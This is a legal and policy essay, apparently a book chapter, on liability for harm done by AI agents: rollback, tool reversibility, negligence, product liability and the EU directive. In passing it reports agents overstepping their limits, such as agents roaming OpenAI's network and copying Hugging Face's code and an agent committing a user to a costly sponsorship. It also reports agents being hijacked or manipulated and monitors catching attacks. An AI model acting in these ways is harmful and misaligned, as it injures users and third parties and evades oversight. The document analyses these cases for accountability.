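In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose extending reversal well beyond payments, with rollback systems that can void or undo an agent's actions and a standard way for people to request a rollback. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. Chan and colleagues want similar systems wherever agents work that can handle many more requests than today's.

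Rollback could also stop harm from spreading. If an agent sends other agents a message that hijacks them and makes them pass it on, whoever runs the messaging system could withdraw the message before more agents read it. Two users might also let their agents trade on condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. This condition would settle in advance the question that divided the judges in the Quoine case.

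Reversing agents' actions costs companies money. An online shop that can't tell which orders will be reversed has trouble predicting demand, and checking requests for reversal takes staff or computing power. Chan and colleagues therefore expect companies to resist, and think governments may need to step in. They also accept that some actions, such as a robot injuring someone, can't be undone. They suggest that rollback might repair the harm when an agent leaks sensitive information, but that seems too hopeful once someone has read the information.

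Chan and colleagues warn mainly about moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. If reversal is easy, developers have less reason to build good oversight into their agents, and users have less reason to watch them. Whoever runs the rollback system then bears the losses from poor monitoring. They suggest borrowing from insurance by charging users a premium, or by making them pay either a fixed first part of any loss or a share of the whole loss.

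The choice between the last two affects how long users keep watching. Regulation E's $50 works like a fixed first part. If the login in the earlier example counts as stolen, the user's share reaches $500 on 5 June and stays there for 12 weeks while the agent pays out another $25,500. If the user instead paid 10% of every wrong payment, each day of delay would cost them $30, so they would always have a reason to check the account. But a user who missed the problem for 100 days would owe $3,000, which many households could not afford.

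### Which actions can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are. It applies the scheme to 536 tools, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, from 20 servers that agents can connect to.

| Class | What can be recovered | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changed, so there is nothing to recover | Act freely | 333 |
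| R1 | The exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | 31 |
| R2 | An acceptable equivalent, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 (57%) are classed as irreversible. That figure doesn't measure how often agents use them. The ratings are drafts that the researchers made with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI suggestions, and agreed with the draft on 75. In 67 of the 73 disagreements, Sufi's rating was more pessimistic.

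An action is in class R1 only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. The wrong refunds in the marketplace example fail the third condition once sellers' payments start to bounce. The agents' download of Hugging Face's source code failed it immediately.

Waghmare and Sufi then replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when their system would have made the agent ask for permission. Once the agent has read data, the system treats any action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where the researchers could identify such an action. A simpler rule, which requires permission before any action that changes something, would have paused 18.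 The system would have paused the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

Both rules would have interrupted users often. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the new system would have asked for permission 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The agent completed its task in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of the 770 would have finished without a request under the new system. People who receive that many requests may start approving them without reading them, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise about human oversight generally. The replay could not measure this because no real users took part.

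The most useful experiments tested what happens when somebody keeps working after the agent's mistake. In one, an agent edited a file, a colleague then changed another paragraph, and the researchers restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all four versions of the file, this removed the colleague's work along with the mistake. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit worked in all four. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, that method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

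Other kinds of data had the same problem. After an agent created a database table and someone added a row to it, deleting the table erased the new row too. In Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the standard undo command removed a colleague's later contribution from the current version and left the agent's in place. These are reliance losses, like those of the buyers in 2010 who had resold shares before the exchanges cancelled their purchases. Later detection makes such losses more likely, and may make an action much harder to reverse, because more people have had time to build on the agent's work.

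Whether an agent's action can be reversed also depends on small technical details. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box and then reopened it, the text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Drafts in a more elaborate editor were lost in all three. The browser and the editor therefore determine whether a draft can be recovered after an agent closes a tab, and the user may not know whether it can until afterwards.

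### Agents that remember

Reversal is even harder when an agent keeps notes between tasks, because a wrong note can cause new errors as long as it remains. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works, mostly research on how agents store and use such information. The survey found that 269 deal with retrieving the information and only 27 offer any form of rollback.

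Even the count of 27 overstates how many systems could help a victim, because it combines systems that restore an agent's notes, systems that compensate for a half-finished task, and systems that reverse effects in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues say the last kind is even rarer. The survey covers published research, so commercial products may do better, but it suggests that researchers have put far more work into helping agents remember than into repairing what agents do when they act on a false memory.

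To repair the damage, someone must know which of the agent's actions relied on which saved note. Suppose that in January an agent saves a note with the wrong bank details for a supplier, then pays $300 into that account every month until an accountant notices in June. Correcting the note protects July's payment but doesn't recover the first six, worth $1,800, from the stranger's account. Unless the agent recorded which details it used each time, the accountant must search every payment since January to find those six.

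## Negligence: when slow detection is a fault

When nobody can undo the harm an agent did, the victim needs someone else to pay for it. Outsiders have no contract to rely on, so their main legal claim is negligence. They must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

### The duty to keep watch

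Developers will find it hard to deny that they owe a duty of care. Van der Merwe and colleagues (2024) think a company could be liable for careless containment if its researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Their example resembles the Hugging Face attack. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch adds that software developers usually have a duty to build reliable software and to tell users how to use it safely.

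A deployer's duty depends on what it uses the agent for. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care whether or not an agent helps with the diagnosis, but Herbosch warns that in some settings deployers may owe no duty. Where a duty exists, blaming the agent is a weak defence. Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI* that California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defence in itself.

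### A barge with nobody on board

The best-known American test for breach comes from a case about slow detection. In New York harbour in January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the ropes holding a barge, the Anna C, and wrongly judged them secure. The barge drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. It sank, although two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat. Nobody knew it was leaking because its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier.

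Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, set out the test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*. The court held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, because other vessels were constantly moving barges around it. Since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", the court left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

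For a detection window, *L* should include only the loss that the precaution would have prevented. If the marketplace whose agent paid out $200 a minute in wrong refunds can expect such an error once every two years, *P* is 0.5 a year. The table applies the formula to three precautions for this marketplace, with invented costs.

| Precaution | Loss avoided per incident | Expected saving per year | Cost per year | Negligent to omit? |
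|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faster monitor (alarm after 10 minutes, not 30) | $4,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Trained staff (triage in 20 minutes, not 60) | $8,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Yes |
| An automatic pause in refunds while staff examine an alarm | $15,000 | $7,500 | $5,000 | Yes |

The pause costs $5,000 a year because there are 100 false alarms, and each one holds up honest refunds for an hour at a cost of $50. With 200 false alarms, the pause would cost $10,000, and the marketplace could reasonably do without it.

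A court also has to judge each precaution in light of the others the company already has, because one can reduce the benefit of another. Once refunds pause automatically, faster triage no longer prevents any wrong refunds. It still shortens each false alarm by 40 minutes, which saves about $3,300 a year, barely enough to justify its $3,000 cost.

Real cases rarely come with such figures. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that *P* is hard to estimate because companies keep records of AI failures to themselves. *B* is also unclear when a model finds patterns that people cannot see, since a person may be unable to check its work with any amount of effort. Htin fears that courts will rely on hindsight instead and assume that any accident proves a lack of care. The missing figures seem to be less of a problem for staffing and pauses than for monitors,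 because a company knows what it pays its staff and what an hour's interruption costs.

### Why an ignored alarm is easier to prove

A claimant who complains of a slow monitor has to show that a better one was available at a reasonable price and would have caught this particular error sooner. That usually takes expert witnesses and access to the company's test results. If staff ignored an alarm, the monitor had already detected the problem, and the company's own records may show when staff learned of the danger and what they did next.

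An alarm also changes the result of Hand's formula. In the marketplace example, the chance that a refund error starts in any given hour is about 1 in 17,500. After an alarm, the chance that one is under way is about 1 in 200. Leaving refunds running would then cost $75 on average (1/200 of $15,000), while pausing them costs $50, so a short pause can be justified even when nearly all alarms are false.

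OpenAI's staff investigated their alert of 27 June 2026 and then advised that the test could continue. They had already seen agents moving through the company's network, so that advice is hard to defend unless stopping the test would have been very expensive.

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July may be even harder to defend. Even if the leaders did not know what the responders found in June, courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work.

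A company can be negligent for failing to install a monitor, even if nobody else in its industry has one. Otherwise, holding companies liable for ignoring alarms could reward those that have none.

### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. A government radio station broadcast weather forecasts twice a day. Four other tows on the same route had taken shelter, at least three of them after receiving the morning forecast or something like it. The Hooper and the Montrose did not get the forecasts because their only radios were the captains' own sets, which were not working.

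In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held a tug owner responsible for not supplying its tugs with radios, although only one company in the trade did so. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

An AI company therefore can't excuse a response time of several hours merely by showing that its competitors are as slow. But a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and the other tows had shown that the forecasts were useful. Someone suing an AI company would want similar evidence, such as proof that a competitor stops its agents within an hour of an alarm. OpenAI's new limits, which give staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert before they pause the work, could provide that evidence against other companies. They would help Hugging Face less, because American courts generally do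 not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence.

Htin would give more weight to industry practice and let a company use compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care. Texas already protects developers that follow a recognised risk management framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Such rules give companies some certainty, but following a general framework doesn't show that anyone responded sensibly to a particular alarm.

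### Paying only for the later harm

A defendant whose only fault was to act too slowly should pay only for the harm that happened after it should have acted. The Second Circuit divided the Anna C's losses this way. The missing attendant could not have prevented the collision, so the barge's owner recovered the full cost of the hole. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the two companies responsible for the loose ropes bore a third each.

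Under this rule, Hugging Face's claim depends heavily on which fault it alleges. It could not base a claim on OpenAI's slow response of 19 July, because its recorded losses had already ended by then. In the Medicare case, Services Australia could claim only for losses caused by OpenAI's delay in telling it, and there may be none unless someone else used the flaw during that delay.

The advice of 27 June came before all of Hugging Face's losses, but causation is uncertain because an earlier stop might only have delayed the attack. Herbosch compares such problems to medical malpractice, where nobody can be sure that better treatment would have cured the patient. Normally a claimant must show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Some American courts instead award 40% of the damages to a patient who lost a 40% chance of recovery, but they have mostly limited this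 approach to medical cases.

Faster detection cannot prevent damage that an agent does in a single step. Yao recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao would look for the fault in the agent's design, which should have required Heyneman's approval before any large financial commitment.

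### Losses that are only financial

Negligence law also restricts claims for purely financial loss, such as the packaging firm's loss when it had to borrow because a marketplace seller's payment bounced. Herbosch cites an influential restatement of American law that recognizes no general duty to avoid causing such losses. One reason is that financial losses spread. The packaging firm might pay its own supplier late, and that supplier might then miss a loan payment. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability when its total would be enormous or impossible to determine.

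The restriction excludes many losses that AI agents are likely to cause. Hugging Face would probably argue that the cost of rebuilding its machines was property damage, but a court might not accept that copying source code damaged anything.

There is an exception for people who reasonably rely on false information that a business carelessly supplies for their guidance. It could matter at the notice stage. If Services Australia had delayed changing passwords because of OpenAI's false reassurance about credentials, and suffered a loss, it might have a claim, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI made the statement carelessly.

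### When the victim could have stopped it

Suppose a building manager's AI agent mistakenly cuts the power to a neighbouring caterer's freezer. The manager's staff ignore an alarm when they should have responded and restored the power by 10:00. From then on, food spoils at $100 a minute. The caterer's own alarm sounds at 10:20. The caterer could move the food at once but doesn't do so until 11:00, when the loss has reached $6,000. The manager could also have restored the power at any time.

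| Rule | Effect | Caterer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | The caterer's carelessness defeats the whole claim | $0 |
| Mitigation | The caterer bears all the loss it could have avoided after 10:20 | $2,000 |
| Comparative fault | The two share the loss after 10:20, here equally | $4,000 |
| Last clear chance | The manager knew of the danger and could still have ended it, so bears everything | $6,000 |

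Contributory negligence was once the general rule in England and America, and a few American states still use it. The doctrine of last clear chance softened it. In an English case of 1842, a wagon driver had to pay for running over a donkey that its owner had carelessly left in the road, because the driver could still have avoided it. Most states have since moved to some form of comparative fault. These rules all depend on who could have prevented the harm, but they lead to different results when both sides could have stopped it up to the last moment.

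The order in which a court applies the rules can also affect the award. *Sequencing in damages* (Cheng, Guttel and Procaccia, 2022) examines this question. Suppose the caterer was also 20% to blame for the original power cut. If the court first deducts the $4,000 that the caterer could have avoided and then takes off 20%, the caterer gets $1,600. If the court takes off the 20% first, the caterer gets $800.

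Economists have studied how such rules affect people who act one after another. Wittman (1981), in *Optimal Pricing of Sequential Inputs*, treats last clear chance and mitigation as related doctrines. Shavell (1983), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, finds that both sides take the right amount of care under a rule that leads the second party to act properly if, and only if, the first party did.

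The words "only when" give the manager a strong reason to be careful, because it has to pay for everything that follows from its own carelessness. Although it seems better for the caterer always to save the food, a rule that made the caterer always act or bear the loss would let the manager skimp on monitoring and leave the caterer to deal with the results.

The weakness of this approach is that companies are sometimes careless even when they bear the full cost, as Knight Capital was. A caterer who is sure of full payment may then let good food spoil. Shavell (1982), an earlier version of the paper, also warns that the result may not hold in an important extension of the model.

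A reasonable compromise would reduce an outsider's recovery only for losses that followed its failure to act on a warning it had received. The caterer would have to respond to its freezer alarm but would not have to buy a monitor to guard against other people's agents. The mitigation rule in contract law has a similar aim. Posner explains in *Contract Remedies* that such rules award less than full compensation to encourage the injured party to behave sensibly.

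Herbosch would go further in protecting victims, because most of them cannot change their behaviour in response to liability. That is true of someone whose medical records an agent leaks, but less true of a technology company with its own security team. The barge case suggests that such a company should sometimes have to keep watch even without a warning. If a court thought that Hugging Face should have had staff ready to respond to an attack on a Saturday, it might reduce the damages awarded to the company for what the agents took later that weekend.

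### Evidence in the defendant's hands

Most of these arguments depend on logs that the defendant controls. Yao argues that a court with a full record of instructions, actions and approvals can find the point at which an agent departed from its task. The detection window starts there, and the court can compare that time with the times of the alarm and the intervention. If logs are missing or self-serving, Yao would let the court draw conclusions against whoever controlled them, or make that party prove it took care.

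Without such a rule, a company that keeps no record of its alarms would be safer in court than one that records them all. Htin proposes a broader rule, under which a court would presume negligence whenever an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a standard risk-management process. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest treating a system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care went into it. Such evidence would help a claimant show that a system had no way to pause, but would be of little use in showing whether anyone responded to a particular alarm.

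### Blaming the person at the screen

The records may also make an employee look careless for missing something that few people would have noticed. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people through a simulated fire. Every participant had already seen the robot malfunction, yet they all followed it towards a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. People also become less attentive when they watch a system that nearly always works. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged its safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

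AI agents make monitoring harder because they can act faster than anyone can follow. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, concludes that human oversight is inadequate on its own, and that AI monitors have many of the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Under Hand's formula, asking someone to stare at a screen all day is a poor precaution because it costs a lot and catches little, so the company may be at fault for relying on it. Employers normally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the victim can usually still be compensated when an employee is blamed. Victims are more likely to go uncompensated when the person who was supposed to be watching is a customer with little money, or the victim.

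To test where such blame goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors online. Each juror read two of four short cases and divided the fault in each case among the victim, the AI system, the company that supplied it and its user. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

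Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. They and a few others gave 97 usable answers that assigned the system some fault. In 71 of these (73%), participants moved some of the system's share to the victim, the user or both, instead of assigning it all to the company. One participant first gave the victim 10% of the fault and the AI system 15%, then raised the victim's share to 25%. On a $100,000 loss, this would cut the victim's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

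The 73% figure overstates the problem because it includes people who raised everyone's share in proportion. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for that, the victim or user still took on extra blame in 26 of 95 answers (27%). Some of these changes may just be participants changing their minds, since no group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list. Participants also read short descriptions and, unlike a real jury, never discussed the cases with one another.

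One of the cases resembles the caterer's alarm. An AI system deleted business data from a shared server after the server's manager, who was the victim, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Once the AI system was removed from the list of parties that could be assigned fault, participants gave the manager an average of 41% of it. Jurors may therefore be quite hard on victims who ignore warnings, even when an AI system does the damage.

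In some states, a victim who is at least 50% at fault recovers no damages. One participant put the manager's share of the fault at 50%, then lowered it to 49% after learning of this rule, while giving the same reasons. Such changes were rare. Among participants who learned of a rule with a sharp cut-off, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who did not learn of one.

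Nguyen and colleagues propose that a victim should be able to collect the whole award from any company or user that was negligent in deploying or using generative AI. This would help the victim when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers where the extra blame went only to the victim, because the award would be smaller.

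## Product liability: whether a late alarm is a defect

Under product liability, a company that sells a defective AI agent must pay for the harm the defect causes. The victim often doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, which a negligence claim would require.

Suppose a family subscribes to an agent that looks after their home computer. At 2 pm, a parent asks it to remove duplicate photos. The agent deletes originals as well, at 100 files a minute. The parent notices at 2:30 and types an instruction to stop, but the agent doesn't read new messages until it finishes a task. The maker's monitor blocks the agent at 3 pm, after it has permanently deleted 6,000 files. The family could blame the deletions, the slow monitor or the lack of a working way to stop the agent, and how much compensation they get may depend on which they choose.

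### Defects in American law

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many state courts follow, recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and sellers are liable for it no matter how careful they were. A design defect exists if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without that alternative. A product can also be defective because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings. Some states judge a design partly or wholly by the safety an ordinary consumer would expect.

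Manufacturing defects are hard to find in AI models because every customer uses the same model, so no copy departs from the design. Herbosch would treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable even if it had taken every possible care. A monitor could have a more ordinary manufacturing defect. If the installer failed to install it on this family's computer, much as happened with one of Knight Capital's servers, the family received something different from what the maker had designed.

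Most claims about a detection window would concern design. The table shows what each alternative would have saved.

| Alleged design defect | Safer alternative | Files lost anyway | Files lost because of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes originals | It asks before deleting anything but an exact copy | 0 | 6,000 |
| Deletion is permanent | The agent keeps deleted files for 30 days | 0 | 6,000 |
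| The monitor is slow | The monitor blocks the agent after 10 minutes | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| The stop instruction doesn't work | The agent stops at 2:30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

A claim about the deletions covers every file, but the family's expert would have to show that the maker could have prevented this error without making the agent much less useful. A claim about the stop button is easier to make, since people can stop most other programs with a click, but it covers only half the files. The family's best claim is probably that the deletion was permanent. Computers have had recycle bins for decades, and with one the family could have recovered every file, however late the alarm came.

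American courts have already dealt with defects that, like a slow monitor, add to harm they didn't start. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker could be liable for a steering column that worsened a driver's injuries in a head-on collision but hadn't caused the collision. The carmaker owes only for the additional injury. By the same reasoning, the agent's maker would owe for the last 5,000 files. If nobody can separate the additional harm from the rest, the seller owes for all of it under the Restatement, though some states require the claimant to prove the difference. A maker whose logs don't show when each file disappeared might therefore owe for all 6,000.

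Whether a faster monitor is a reasonable alternative depends on its cost, much as in Judge Hand's formula for negligence, but a maker can spread that cost over all its customers. Suppose a faster monitor costs $200,000 a year and protects 100,000 households, which is $2 per household. If one household in 1,000 has an incident each year in which the faster alarm would save it $3,000, the benefit is $3 per household. The maker should then provide the faster monitor, even though no family would buy one just for itself.

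If the maker told customers to keep backups, it has a better defense against a claim of inadequate warnings. But under the Restatement, a warning generally doesn't excuse the maker for leaving in a danger that a reasonable design would have removed.

### Whether an agent is a product

These rules apply only if the agent is a product, and software companies have long argued that they supply services. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida rejected a version of that argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* reports that the court treated the app as a product where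 the alleged defect lay in its design rather than its ideas or expressions.

Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces this reasoning to earlier litigation over social media addiction. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the court refused to let the defendants seek an early appeal. The May ruling only allowed the mother's claim to continue. It did not find the app defective, and it doesn't bind other courts.

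Companies are still contesting whether chatbots are products or services that deliver speech. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* describes this dispute in two later cases, *Raine* and *First County Bank*, and argues that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers chatbots' output. If courts agree, most injury claims based on what a chatbot wrote would probably fail.

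The family has an easier case because their complaint is about deleted files and a missing stop button, not about anything the agent wrote. Their difficulty is recovering for the loss, since American product liability generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product, and a court might not count a digital photo as property. Even if it did, most family photos have almost no market value.

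### Dangers discovered after the sale

A maker may discover a danger only after customers have the product. The Restatement requires a warning after sale if a reasonable seller would give one. This duty applies only if the seller knows, or has reason to know, of a substantial risk, can identify customers who are probably unaware of it, and can reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort. Many states, but not all, recognise some form of this duty.

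Makers of online agents can usually meet these conditions easily. Suppose 30 other customers had reported the same deletions on Monday. The maker has every customer's email address and can put a message in the agent itself, so it could have warned everyone on Tuesday at very little expense. The family could then have switched off their agent before it did anything wrong on Thursday, so the delay that mattered to them began on Monday.

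The seller's duty usually ends with the warning. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. That limit made sense when repairing a product meant bringing thousands of machines back to a factory, but it is harder to defend when the maker can repair every copy of its software overnight.

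A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn. That argument would be harder to make if a company's own agent were the danger and its own monitor had raised the alarm.

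### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would remove the doubt about whether AI is a product. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, lists four grounds for suing a developer: careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. A breach of a safety law would count as a defect. A court could also infer a defect from some incidents, which would help a family that cannot explain why the monitor took an hour.

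Under the proposed federal law, deployers could be liable for misusing an agent or modifying it without authorisation, but they could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says that victims would have four years to sue and that the law would cover harm done before its enactment. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that it would override state law only where the two conflict.

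The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and gained cosponsors in March 2026, but it has not become law. Hawley has since announced another bill. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he called AI agents "a product" and promoted a plan to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than a defect, so the newer plan alone would probably help fewer victims.

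### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) treats software as a product, a question American courts are still arguing about. It replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

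Older products stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or an AI system's continued learning changes them substantially. The directive then treats the changed product as new from that moment. An agent released in November 2026 could therefore come under the new law after a major update in 2027.

A directive takes effect through national laws. Germany's parliament passed its version on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A family can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria acts, an Austrian family would have to rely on the old law. Courts would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allowed. Under the old law, victims bear the first €500 of property damage, a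 deduction that the directive removes.

### Which part of the window counts as a defect

Under Article 4, software is a product whether it runs on the family's computer or on the maker's servers. The manufacturer is whoever develops it or sells it under their own name. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that puts its brand on an agent is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, though not for lost money. Januschewsky thinks a business doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally.

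The directive excludes services, except for digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Such a service counts as part of the product if the maker controls it. A monitor on the maker's servers probably qualifies, but staff who take 40 minutes to read an alarm probably don't, so their delay may be a matter for negligence law. The family could still argue that a safe agent would have paused without waiting for the staff.

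Article 7 defines a defect as a lack of the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The family doesn't have to propose a better design, or even show whether the deletions, the monitor or the stop button made the product defective, because the court judges the product as a whole. The public may accept that an agent will occasionally delete the wrong photo, but is much less likely to accept one that keeps deleting photos for an hour, including half an hour after its owner has told it to stop. A long detection window can therefore turn a tolerable mistake into a defect, although the maker might argue that it is liable only for files lost after a safe agent would have stopped.

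The maker can't avoid liability just by warning that its agent makes mistakes, or by blaming the agent's ability to learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But the family can't win merely by showing that a competitor sells a faster monitor, or that the maker released one a week later, though in an American design case the competitor's monitor could be some of their best evidence.

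Some companies sell monitors as separate products. Under European Union law, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider any failure to prevent damage if that is the product's purpose. The EU gives a smoke alarm as an example. A smoke alarm that sounds after the kitchen has burnt down has failed, and a monitor that takes an hour to notice thousands of deletions looks similar. Its maker would reply that no monitor catches everything, and Anthropic's tests of its own monitor support that. Courts will have to decide how many misses the public should expect, and they have little experience of doing so.

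### Control after the sale

A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes that defence where the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can still send updates has that control.

If the family's agent worked well until a faulty update in June, the maker can't use its condition in January as a defence. It may also lose that defence if it learnt of the deletions on Monday and hadn't sent a repair by Thursday. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a maker that withholds a necessary one risks liability. This goes further than the American duty to warn, which the maker might satisfy with an email. If the family carelessly failed to install a repair, however, the court could reduce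 or refuse their compensation.

The maker can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the relevant time. That would be difficult here, because agents have wrongly deleted data before, but it might work for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had seen.

### Proving the delay

Once the family has shown that their claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order can cover documents the maker would have to compile, such as a timeline of alarms and responses. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

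Article 10 requires the court to presume that the agent was defective if the maker doesn't comply, if the agent lacks a legally required logging function, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. An agent that deletes originals when asked to remove duplicates is arguably as clear a case. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect was likely, and they don't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

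These rules reduce the advantage that negligence law may give to companies with poor records. But Article 9 helps only people who have already gone to court, so it does not help someone who never learns that an agent harmed them. Article 16 offers some protection when a company does not disclose harm, because the three-year limit for suing starts only when the victim knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. In most cases, though, the right to compensation still expires ten years after the product went on the market.

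If a defect in one company's model made another company's agent defective, the family can claim the full amount from either company. A hacker's involvement doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective agent owes, so hidden instructions in an email would not excuse the maker of an agent with poor defences. The maker's terms also cannot limit or exclude its liability to the family.

### Losses outside the directive

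The directive makes claims easier to prove but limits the losses it covers. Compensation is available only for harm suffered by natural persons, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the destruction or corruption of data.

| Loss | Recoverable under the directive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos with no backup | Yes | Private data |
| Photos the family can restore free from a backup | Usually not | No material loss |
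| A parent's work invoices on the same computer | No | The exclusion covers data with any professional use |
| A ruined laptop that served for both home and work | Yes | Only property with an exclusively professional use is excluded |
| Wrong payments from a bank account | No | Purely financial loss |
| Medical records sent to a stranger | No | A privacy breach, which data protection law covers separately |
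| Hugging Face's servers | No | The victim is a company |

If a specialist charges €1,500 to recover the photos, the maker owes that sum. Whether it must also pay for the family's distress depends on national law.

Most of the losses AI agents are known to have caused would not qualify for compensation under the directive. Hugging Face and Services Australia could not claim under it, nor could a person whose agent sent money to the wrong account. They keep any claims they have under other laws, but those laws may require proof of carelessness.

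### A model that nobody has released

American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, so it does not cover a model that a company keeps to itself, however dangerous the model is. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence or some other claim. The AI LEAD Act might not change this, because its liability for dangerous products depends on a sale, although its liability for careless design could apply without one.

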